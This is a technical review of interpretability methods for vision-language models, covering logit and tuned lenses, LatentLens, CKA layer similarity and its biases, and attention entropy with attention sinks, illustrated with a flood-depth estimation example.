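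Belrose and colleagues argue that this target doesn't reward the translator for learning more than the model has learned. That seems right, but the translator can still compute the same output differently from the model. If a model usually answers "deep" when a photograph contains a truck, a translator trained on flood photographs could predict "deep" from the truck before any layer has computed the water level. Belrose and colleagues train on general text, which makes this shortcut less likely.

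The paper also tests whether the tuned lens relies on features that the model uses. It finds the directions in a hidden state that most affect the lens, erases each one, and measures the change in the model's own output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its effect on the model, and no direction strongly affected the lens while barely affecting the model. This is good evidence about next-word prediction in text, but it would take a separate test to show whether the tuned lens reads water depth from features that a VLM uses.

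Switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens can change which inputs seem to need many layers. Belrose and colleagues defined prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top predicted word stops changing, and compared it with how late in training the model learned each example. On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks.

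### Visual tokens are a different case

The positions discussed so far are ones where the model learned to predict the next word. LLaVA's training applies no loss to the model's output at visual tokens, so nothing directly pushes their final hidden states towards any word. If the top word at a patch showing a car is "car", training did not directly require that result. The lens can't be applied to image patches in Llama 3.2 Vision, because its decoder has no hidden states for them.

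*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5. It found that the connector's output is meaningless when decoded into words, but that visual tokens increasingly decode to words matching the image content over the decoder's layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives examples of the same pattern, such as patches on a plate that decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

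To test where object information is located, Neo and colleagues replaced chosen visual tokens with an average visual token before the decoder's first layer. They then counted how many initially correct identifications became wrong.

| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Errors when describing the image (%) | Errors on open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
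| On the object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 71.8 | 86.7 |
| Tokens with unusually large norms | 3.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

The last row tests the alternative idea that a few background tokens hold a summary of the whole image. Neo and colleagues kept only images in which masking the object's pixels made the model fail, so the model needed those pixels. The vision encoder could still have moved the information to other patches, but the experiment suggests that most of it stays near the object. The experiment does not show which decoder layers use the information, because the replacement happens before the first layer.

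The logit lens can also miss information in late layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches at layers 26 to 28 decode to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers remove a component that they attribute to a general bias towards text, the same patches decode to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". These are selected examples, but they seem to be a real instance of the two-dimensional case, in which the information was present but the output matrix alone did not reveal it.

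### LatentLens

Krojer and colleagues suspected that the output matrix was the wrong thing to compare visual tokens with. Their method, LatentLens, compares them with the hidden states of words in sentences:

1. Run about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and store the hidden states of their words at eight layers, with at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer.
2. Take the hidden state of a visual token at any layer and find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity.
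3. Return the words that those states belong to, along with their phrases.

A patch on a church tower might match the hidden state of the word "clocks" in a description of a stone tower with gold clocks. The method requires no training. The best match may come from a different layer than the visual token.

The study covered 15 VLMs. Nine each paired one of three language models with one of three vision encoders, and only the connector was trained. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. For each of 100 sampled patches per model, GPT-5 received the image, the marked region and the top five words from one method. It labelled related words as concrete (visible in the region), abstract (conceptually related) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A patch's token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words was related in any of these ways.

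Averaged over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 24% with the logit lens, and 32% by comparison with the model's input word embeddings. These shares varied widely between models. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 55 to 62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33 to 35% on two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

The two lenses also differ in how the share of interpretable visual tokens changes across layers. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable in early layers of the nine trained combinations, and for most combinations many more were interpretable in late ones. With LatentLens, the share was high from the start, mostly between 60 and 85%. The rise with the logit lens therefore mainly shows visual tokens moving closer to the output matrix's directions, and is poor evidence that image content only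 becomes available late. Visual tokens entering the decoder were most similar to text states from middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, which helps explain why input embeddings and the output matrix were both poor matches for them.

A tuned lens did not close the gap. Krojer and colleagues trained translators on the visual tokens of 2,000 images and got these average percentages of interpretable tokens:

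| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

One likely reason is that the translators learn to imitate the final layer's output at visual tokens, and the model was never trained on its output there. This does not explain the last row, where the tuned lens helped in early layers but lost 31 to 44 points in late layers that had worked well with the plain logit lens. The translators started as identity maps, so they could have matched the plain logit lens in those late layers by leaving the states unchanged. Perhaps their training went wrong there.

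### What "interpretable" leaves open

GPT-5, the judge, agreed with the researchers' own labels on 84.4% of 1,020 examples, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance (here about 51%) and 1 is perfect. This agreement is reasonable, and errors at this rate are unlikely to account for the 44-point gap between LatentLens and the logit lens. However, each score for a single layer of a single model is based on 100 patches, so a score near 68% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and small differences between layers could be due to chance.

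I think the definition is a bigger concern than the judge's accuracy. One match in five words is a generous standard, and the most frequent abstract matches include "foreground" and "background", which fit almost any photograph. LatentLens also has an advantage because its candidate words come from image descriptions, while the logit lens often returns punctuation or word fragments. But the score was only about 12% with a connector that had barely been trained, so favourable candidates alone cannot produce 68%.

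A token can also count as interpretable without containing what a task needs. A patch of floodwater that matches "water" counts as interpretable whether the water is 10 or 100 cm deep. A token may also contain what a task needs without being interpretable. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, to about 38%. The hidden states may have held positions in a form that matched few words. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether their interpretations affect what a VLM answers.

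### Image details in the top logits

The logits at the answer position contain information beyond the answer itself. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs questions about computer-generated scenes that could be answered in one word, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained small nonlinear probes to predict scene details from the final logits at the first answer token.

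For Qwen3-VL, the two highest logits, in practice "yes" and "no", predicted the object's colour with 16% accuracy, compared with 12% by chance. With about as many logits as the model has layers, accuracy rose to 84%, matching the best hidden state. Many questions name the colour, so some of this accuracy comes from the text. But about 20 logits were also enough to predict, with high accuracy, object properties that the question didn't mention. The number of other objects in the scene could also be partly recovered.

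A word that ranks high at layer 23 may therefore describe the image but be unrelated to the question. For example, a red truck could raise the rank of "red" while the model estimates the water's depth. The experiment does not show that this happens with colour words specifically, because its probes could use any pattern in the scores.

Colour accuracy for Qwen3-VL fell back to chance with the largest set of logits, which had 15 times as many logits as the model has layers. This set contains every logit in the smaller sets, so the information was still there, but the probe failed to extract it.

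Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that hidden states predicted object properties best at an intermediate layer. Logits obtained from the same models with a tuned lens predicted those properties best at the final layer, so the best layer depended on whether the predictions used hidden states or logits.

### Answers that take several tokens

The lens scores single vocabulary entries, so it is hard to use for answers that take several tokens. Some tokenisers split every number into digits. The first token of "30" is then "3", which is also the first token of 3, 35 and 300, so a high score for "3" at layer 23 doesn't distinguish a depth of 3 cm from one of 300 cm. If the model instead favours 29 cm, the first token is "2", and the margin counts a one-centimetre error as a wrong answer. This problem also affects the flood-depth model.

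One solution is to append the first digit to the input, apply the lens again at the next position, and add the log-probabilities of the digits. Each digit then has its own layer profile, and the second is calculated as if the model had got the first digit right. If the tokeniser stores each whole number as one token, a researcher can also average the possible depths at each layer, weighted by their probabilities. This gives an estimate in centimetres, so an answer of 29 counts as nearly correct.

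Words cause a milder version of the problem. Fedzechkina and colleagues count roughly 10 to 13 tokens that are variants of "yes" or "no", such as "Yes" and "NO". If "Yes" is the correct token and "yes" is the highest-scoring other token, the margin can be close to zero even when nearly all the probability is on variants of "yes". Adding up the probabilities of each answer's variants before computing the margin avoids this.

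Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by asking for the main object in an image in a single word, so that they can measure the answer's logit directly. A flood study could likewise ask for "shallow" or "deep". But this is easier than estimating centimetres, and the model may settle on one of two words at a different layer than it settles on a number.

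## What does CKA similarity show about a layer?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of hidden states for the same photographs and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly they arrange those photographs. The score falls if, for instance, two flooded streets lie close together in one set and far apart in the other. A researcher can compute CKA for any pair of layers without answer words or labels such as water depth measurements, but this also means the score is not specific to water depth.

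### From hidden states to a score

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted an older statistic to compare neural networks. To compute its usual form, linear CKA, for n photographs:

1. Choose a token position and stack its hidden states from one layer into a matrix X, with a row for each photograph and a column for each dimension. Build Y in the same way from the other layer.
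2. Subtract from every column its mean over the photographs.
3. Compute CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F), where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every dimension of X and every dimension of Y, up to a factor that cancels in the ratio. The denominator scales the result so that CKA(X, X) = 1.

Comparing photographs instead of dimensions gives the same number. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of centred hidden states, so it shows how similar the layer makes each pair of photographs. The numerator multiplies each entry of XXᵀ by the matching entry of YYᵀ and adds up the products. This calculation doesn't require dimension 7 of X to correspond to dimension 7 of Y, or even the two layers to have the same width.

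Rotating all the hidden states of a layer doesn't change CKA, because XXᵀ stays the same. Multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't either, because the constant cancels. Stretching a single direction does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to such stretching because they proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as examples, which would make it useless for 480 photographs and 4,096 dimensions.

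Stretching a layer's activations along some directions can change its CKA similarity to another layer, but it does not change what an unregularised linear probe can predict from those activations.

### Comparing layers, or comparing models

Researchers use CKA for two kinds of comparison. One is between layers of the same model. Scores for all pairs of layers form a square map, in which groups of similar layers appear as blocks. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, locates the boundaries of these blocks with a transition score,

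δℓ = ‖Mℓ₊₁ − Mℓ‖₂,

where Mℓ is the row of CKA scores between layer ℓ and every layer. A peak in δ marks a place where the arrangement of the inputs changes quickly. Neighbouring layers often score close to 1, which is unsurprising given the residual stream. Some researchers use such scores to choose layers to merge, as in *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025).

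CKA can also compare the same layer before and after further training, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) does in studying how networks lose old skills while learning new ones. Representational drift is defined as 1 − CKA between the base and the tuned model. Fuad and colleagues compare the layers of their flood-depth model with those of the untuned model on 480 synthetic images. The images vary in vehicle size, weather and water depth, and CKA combines the effects of all three.

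CKA's invariance to rotation is a drawback when comparing a base model with its LoRA-tuned version. Networks trained from different random starting points may store the same features along different axes, so comparing them fairly requires allowing for rotation. A base model and its LoRA-tuned version, however, share their frozen weights. If fine-tuning rotated every hidden state at layer 20, the frozen weights of later layers would read the wrong directions, and the answers would probably change completely unless later adapters corrected for the rotation. CKA at layer 20 would still be 1. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), which compares versions of a language model on identical inputs, reports CKA alongside the cosine similarity and absolute difference between matching hidden states, and a rotation would change both of these additional measures.

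CKA can also be undefined. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the hidden states at layers 0 to 2 do not yet depend on the photograph, so if the question is always the same, subtracting the mean leaves a matrix of zeros and the formula becomes 0/0. A CKA value for these layers would have to come from numerical noise, differences in the text, or rows that stand for something other than photographs.

### No label enters the formula

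Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions that account for the variance of the hidden states:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is proportional to the variance of the i-th component of X, and uᵢ is that component's pattern of values across the photographs, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are defined the same way for Y. CKA weights each component by its variance, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

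Suppose a layer of the base model has ten independent directions, each with variance 1, and none is related to whether the flood is deep or shallow. Fine-tuning leaves them as they are and adds an eleventh independent direction with variance 0.1, whose value is +0.32 for deep floods and −0.32 for shallow ones. With many photographs, half of them deep, the score is

CKA = 10 / (√10 × √(10 + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.9995.

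A linear probe's accuracy would rise from chance to perfect, but the drift would be 0.0005, so this layer would look unchanged on a plot of drift by layer.

Now suppose that one of the base model's ten directions already separates deep floods from shallow ones. Fine-tuning keeps that direction and replaces the other nine, which might hold weather or lighting, with nine unrelated ones of the same variance. Only one of the ten directions is shared, so

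CKA = 1 / (√10 × √10) = 0.1.

The drift is 0.9, yet a probe that reads the depth direction works equally well on both models, with the same weights.

The first kind of failure also occurs in trained networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), CKA failed a test of sensitivity to principal components. Removing low-variance components barely changed the score, even when it substantially reduced probe accuracy. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied networks that label the pixels of an image. For two training methods, CKA showed only minor changes in the later part of the network, but a test of functional similarity showed that these changes had a severe effect.

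Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show how CKA relates to linear decoding. For any target z, with one number for each photograph, you can fit a linear readout of z to each of the two sets of hidden states, with a penalty on large weights. The dot product of the two readouts' predictions measures how well they agree. If you average this dot product over random targets that are uncorrelated between photographs and have equal variance, and then normalise it, you get linear CKA. The true water depths therefore affect the score no more than random numbers assigned to the photographs.

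The same framework can compare two representations on one chosen target, z. Their agreement is zᵀK_XK_Yz, where K_X and K_Y are suitably scaled versions of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. In the example with the added eleventh direction, the base and tuned models have zero agreement on the depth label because the base model's readout predicts nothing. Comparing the tuned model with itself gives a positive value. Harvey and colleagues suggest that such a score could be useful for testing specific hypotheses. However, it lacks CKA's main convenience, which is that CKA needs no labels.

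### A few large values can decide the score

The CKA formula multiplies variances together, so directions with large variance count far more than those with small variance. A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another has 100 times its variance and, if both sets of activations share the two directions, 10,000 times its weight in the numerator. If a layer has ten directions of equal variance and fine-tuning only scales one of them by ten, CKA drops from 1 to 0.34.

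A single large direction shared by two models can make CKA high even when their other directions are unrelated. Suppose two models share one direction with variance 1,000, and each also has 100 directions with variance 1 that are uncorrelated with the other model's. CKA is then 1,000² / (1,000² + 100), or 0.9999.

Language models often have a few dimensions with extremely large values, called massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models like this, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90% of the variance. In models whose activations grow gradually with depth, it took hundreds of components to explain that much.

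*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA scores can be misleading. It compares two text models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, which score 24.5% and 82.9% on a set of mathematics problems. CKA between their middle layers reached 0.99, and scores varied little across pairs of layers. A few dimensions with very large values dominated these scores. With those dimensions removed, the best-matching layers were closer to the same relative depth in both models, although CKA between the last layers was still only 0.38.

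*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA. This is a sensible check, but those dimensions are not necessarily noise. When Yang and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's hidden states, leaving the massive dimensions out of the objective lowered its final score even further, from 11.3% to 5.6%. Reporting CKA with and without these dimensions would show how much the result depends on them.

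Whether massive activations affect CKA also depends on what the rows represent. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the dominant direction in middle layers to the first token, whose hidden state can be thousands of times larger than usual. When the rows are token positions, that token is an extreme outlier. When each row is a photograph, represented by the hidden state at the first position, that state is the same for every photograph, so subtracting the mean removes it. Dimensions with large values at later positions can still affect CKA if those values vary between photographs.

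### Changing CKA without changing the answers

A single unusual photograph can have a similar effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a set of hidden states, moved some of them a distance c in one direction, and worked out what happens to CKA as c grows. If only one hidden state x moves, the score between the original and the copy approaches

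(‖x‖² / average squared norm) × √PR / (n − 1).

PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions carry most of the variance. It equals 10 when ten directions share the variance equally and is close to 1 when one direction carries nearly all of it. With 480 photographs, a participation ratio of 20 and a hidden state of typical size, the limit is about 0.01, even though 479 of the 480 hidden states are the same in both sets.

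Davari and colleagues tested the effect on a network that sorts small images into ten classes. They took the last layer's hidden states for 10,000 images and fitted linear boundaries between the classes. Then they moved a subset of the hidden states in a direction that crossed none of those boundaries. CKA between the original and modified sets fell quickly towards 0, while the same linear classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image's hidden state also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to be moved much farther.

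They then trained the network to produce chosen CKA maps while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The original accuracy was 85.9%. Training to make all layers similar gave 85.5%, and training to make them dissimilar gave 85.4%. They also produced CKA maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network trained to make all its layers similar, part of one class had moved away from the other images, much as in the theoretical result, although the training objective did not specify this.

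*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. The models were trained to have low CKA with one another, and they did, but their outputs remained very similar.

These experiments were designed to find changes that affect CKA without affecting the output, so they do not show that ordinary fine-tuning makes such changes. Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never meet the problematic cases. But the experiments do show that a low CKA score is not sufficient evidence that a model computes something different.

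### Unrelated data can score 0.9

With few photographs and many dimensions, CKA can be high even for two sets of hidden states that have nothing to do with each other. For independent Gaussian features, the score is approximately

√( p₁p₂ / ((p₁ + n)(p₂ + n)) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give almost the same formula, with n + 1 in place of n. For 480 photographs and 4,096 dimensions in both layers, it comes to about 0.90.

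The two similarity tables match closely because of their diagonals, even though the relationships between different photographs are unrelated. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so every photograph is very similar to itself and hardly similar to any other. Both tables therefore have large entries on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere.

Real hidden states usually concentrate their variance in far fewer than 4,096 directions, which makes the bias smaller. For Gaussian features, the participation ratio can replace p in the formula. With 480 photographs, unrelated data would score about 0.04 at a participation ratio of 20 and about 0.45 at a ratio of 400.

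Drift maps can mislead when the participation ratio differs between layers. If fine-tuning completely rearranged both of these layers, one would show a drift of about 0.96 and the other only about 0.55, so the first would appear to have changed much more.

The usual remedy leaves out the diagonal. Let K̃ and L̃ be the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 be a column of ones. The debiased numerator is

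h(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3)),

and debiased CKA is h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L)). The last two terms in the brackets correct for centring. Murphy and colleagues give its range as −1 to 1, so unrelated data can score slightly below zero as well as slightly above.

Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows. They gave one matrix 1,024 columns and increased the other's from 10 to 250,000. By the formula above, the ordinary score should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71. The debiased score stayed near zero throughout.

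One study also compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same pictures. Shuffling the brain data so that its rows no longer matched the pictures hardly lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was near zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched data. Debiased CKA also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later ones.

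Debiased CKA can still be too low if the researcher has recorded only some of the features. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons in a region. In one of their simulations, two populations have identical representations spread evenly over 300 dimensions, and the researcher records a different random sample of 200 neurons from each. The true CKA is 1, but their approximation gives an average debiased score of about 0.40. Their estimator also corrects for the unrecorded features.

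Every dimension of a VLM's hidden state is available, so the problem arises only if a researcher keeps a random subset to save memory. Keeping the same dimensions in the base and tuned models at least ensures that identical hidden states have a CKA of 1.

Shuffling also provides a baseline for any similarity measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the rows of one matrix many times, recompute the score each time, and set a threshold that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They set scores below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If a study reports only the most similar pair of layers, they also take the highest score from each shuffle, because the best of 1,024 pairs will score high partly by chance. This correction removed much of the earlier evidence that large models converge on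 the same overall geometry, but the overlap in which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

The shuffled baseline is less informative for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because the same layer in the two versions will almost certainly be more similar than shuffled data. The harder problem is deciding how much drift to expect from training unrelated to water depth.

### Where CKA is useful

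CKA works well for matching layers between separately trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points and looked for each layer's counterpart in the other copies. The most similar layer by linear CKA was the correct one 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of the older measures based on canonical correlations. CKA's advantage was much less clear for transformers, the type of network used in language decoders, where all the measures did reasonably well.

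CKA is also useful for finding layers to examine more closely. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. This suggested that the later layers did little for the task. Linear classifiers trained on every layer with the task labels confirmed this, since accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

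Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures together. One option is orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best aligns two sets of hidden states and measures the distance that remains. Harvey and colleagues show that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between linear readouts. Procrustes is the stricter measure because the average difference can be small even when the Procrustes distance is large.

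To link drift to water depth, a researcher could also fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same photographs with the depths shuffled. This copy would still adapt to the style of the images and to answering with a number. If its drift at layer 23 matches that of the model trained on the correct depths, the drift gives no reason to think layer 23 has learned about depth. If the model trained on the correct depths drifts much further, layer 23 is a good candidate for probing.

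## What does attention entropy show about a layer?

Attention entropy uses attention weights, whereas linear probes, the logit lens and CKA use hidden states. It needs one model and no labels or training, but it measures only how widely a text position spreads its attention over the image.

### The effective number of patches

Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, and every head has its own weights. Let a₁, …, aₙ be one head's weights from one text position to the n image positions, rescaled to sum to 1. Their entropy is

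H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ,

where log is the natural logarithm and a weight of zero contributes nothing. If one patch receives all the weight, H is 0. If every patch receives the same weight, H reaches its maximum, log n. This is 6.36 for LLaVA's 576 visual tokens and 7.38 for the 1,600 patches of a 560-pixel image in Llama 3.2 Vision.

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. It is the effective number of positions, or the number of patches that would give the same entropy if attention were spread equally over them. An entropy of 3 corresponds to about 20 patches.

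Rescaling the weights hides how much attention the image receives. In LLaVA, a head that puts 98% of its attention on text and 2% on a single image patch still has an entropy of 0 over the image. Researchers should therefore report the image's share of attention alongside the entropy. In a cross-attention layer this share is always 1, so they should report the gate value instead.

### Averaging weights or averaging entropies

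A layer map has one number per layer, so researchers have to average over heads, and the result depends on whether they average the entropies or average the attention weights first. Suppose one head puts all its weight on the image patch with a car's wheel and another on the patch with the waterline. Each head has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is also 0. If researchers average the weights first, each patch gets 0.5 and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. With 32 heads fixed on 32 different patches, averaging the entropies still gives 0, while averaging the weights first gives log 32, or 3.47.

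Averaging the attention weights across heads and then computing entropy gives a value at least as high as computing each head's entropy and then averaging. The gap between the two values measures how much the heads differ in where they attend. The same applies to averaging over the words of an answer.

Published studies differ in whether they average across heads before or after computing entropy. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) averages the entropies of the heads, while *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) averages their attention weights first. If the weights are averaged first, a high entropy can mean that every head is unfocused or that each head focuses on something different. Reporting both values would distinguish these possibilities.

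### The same entropy for different patches

Entropy does not depend on which patches receive the attention or how they are arranged. If a head swaps the weights of a patch on the waterline and a patch of cloud, its entropy stays the same. Attention to twenty neighbouring patches on a car door also gives the same entropy as attention to twenty patches scattered over the picture with the same weights.

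In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a 12-layer text model from 2018, to solve nested arithmetic problems, such as finding the maximum of a list that contains another list. Layers 6 and 10 had some of the lowest entropies. In layer 6, tokens mostly attended to the operator of their own list, such as "MAX". In layer 10, they mostly attended to the answers of the inner lists. Entropy showed that attention was focused in both layers, but Ballout and colleagues needed the attention maps to see that the layers were doing different things.

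### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention even though its content is irrelevant. In text models, it is usually the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives at least 0.3 of the attention, averaged over all positions. The share of heads with a sink rose to nearly 100% in the middle layers of the text models they studied. The sinks appeared in the same layers as the first token's massive activations, and attention entropy fell sharply in those layers. Preventing these activations in LLaMA3 8B made the sinks disappear.

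A head can have low entropy and still add almost nothing to the hidden state, because it may attend mostly to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero.

Leaving text positions out of the entropy calculation removes this sink, but images also contain sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, mostly in the image background, drew high attention regardless of the text token. These tokens had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the first token. Performance barely changed when they stopped text positions from attending to these tokens, but it fell significantly when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens.

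One sink can change the entropy a great deal. Suppose a head gives 60% of its image attention to a sink and spreads the rest evenly over the other 575 patches. Its entropy is 3.21, or about 25 effective patches, which looks fairly focused. Without the sink, the effective number is 575. A sink can also raise the entropy. If a head splits its attention equally between a sink and the waterline, the effective number is 2 with the sink and 1 without it. Computing entropy with and without sinks would show how much a result depends on them.

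Sinks may still have a function. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on sinks to other visual tokens. Doing this only in heads that already attended mostly to image content raised LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a general test of VLMs, from 31.1 to 33.7. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers and scored 0 on all three tests. Perhaps many heads need sinks to absorb attention harmlessly when no other tokens are relevant.

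### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Ballout and colleagues summarise the early debate, which concerned text models. In 2019, Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, reported that higher attention weights often had little influence on predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the tests behind this conclusion were flawed, and proposed other tests of when attention can serve as an explanation.

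The experiments by Ballout and colleagues support both sides. In the arithmetic task, the correct answer was often the most attended token in layers 7 to 12, so people could often guess BERT's output from its attention map. The maps were clearest in layer 10, and training only that layer gave 86.1% accuracy on the easier version of the task, compared with 80.8% for layer 12. This is some evidence that the attention pattern was informative, but the comparison did not include layer 6, where entropy was also low.

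In a second task, BERT predicted the winner of a tic-tac-toe game with 100% accuracy. Its attention picked out horizontal winning lines but often missed vertical and diagonal ones. The model must still have used the squares in those lines. Earlier layers may have copied information about them to other positions, where later layers could read it.

This can happen in a VLM too, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches before the decoder attends to any of them. A head that attends to a patch of road may get information about the water next to it.

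### Does focused attention predict a correct answer?

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common assumption that a sharp attention map is a sign of a reliable answer. They compared attention with several other signals in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using the correctness of the model's answer as the label for every signal.

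One study averaged the attention weights over heads and answer tokens, then computed their entropy over image patches. It also counted the separate regions that held the most-attended patches. On 3,090 items, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 with the number of regions.

The table shows results on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

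| Signal (AUROC on POPE) | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and number of regions | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Logit-lens margin of the correct answer | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

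Attention contains some information about correctness. Mann and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on the attention maps of all 32 LLaVA layers and got an AUROC of 0.725. This is far below the 0.956 for a single hidden state, but the comparison probably understates how much information attention contains. The probe had 18,432 inputs and about 19 million weights, but the study had at most 2,500 POPE questions for training and testing. Averaging over heads also removed much of the detail.

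If most of LLaVA's mistakes are "yes" answers, a probe on its hidden states can score above chance just by detecting that the answer is "yes". The advantage of probes also varied by task. For PaliGemma, the model's own confidence scored higher than the probe on general questions about images (VQAv2, 0.892 against 0.795) and on questions about text in images (0.859 against 0.806).

The margins grew at different depths in the three models. In LLaVA, the margin changed little up to layer 16, separated correct from incorrect answers best at layer 24, and was largest at the last layer, 31, where it averaged 9.20. PaliGemma's peak was 10.85 at layer 14 of 18, and Qwen2-VL's was 8.40 at its last layer, 27. Computing the margin requires the correct answer, so it cannot be used to warn a user about a mistake. At the last layer, a positive margin means the one-token answer is correct, so the margin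 should separate correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly. If the 0.634 for Qwen2-VL comes from layer 27, something went wrong, such as "yes" being counted as a rival to "Yes".

### Masking patches and switching off neurons

Mann and colleagues also tested whether the models' accuracy depends on the patches that receive the most attention. Masking the top 30% of these patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features, even though its shape does not predict whether an answer is correct. But they report no result for masking a random 30% of patches, so the drop may partly come from losing so much of the image.

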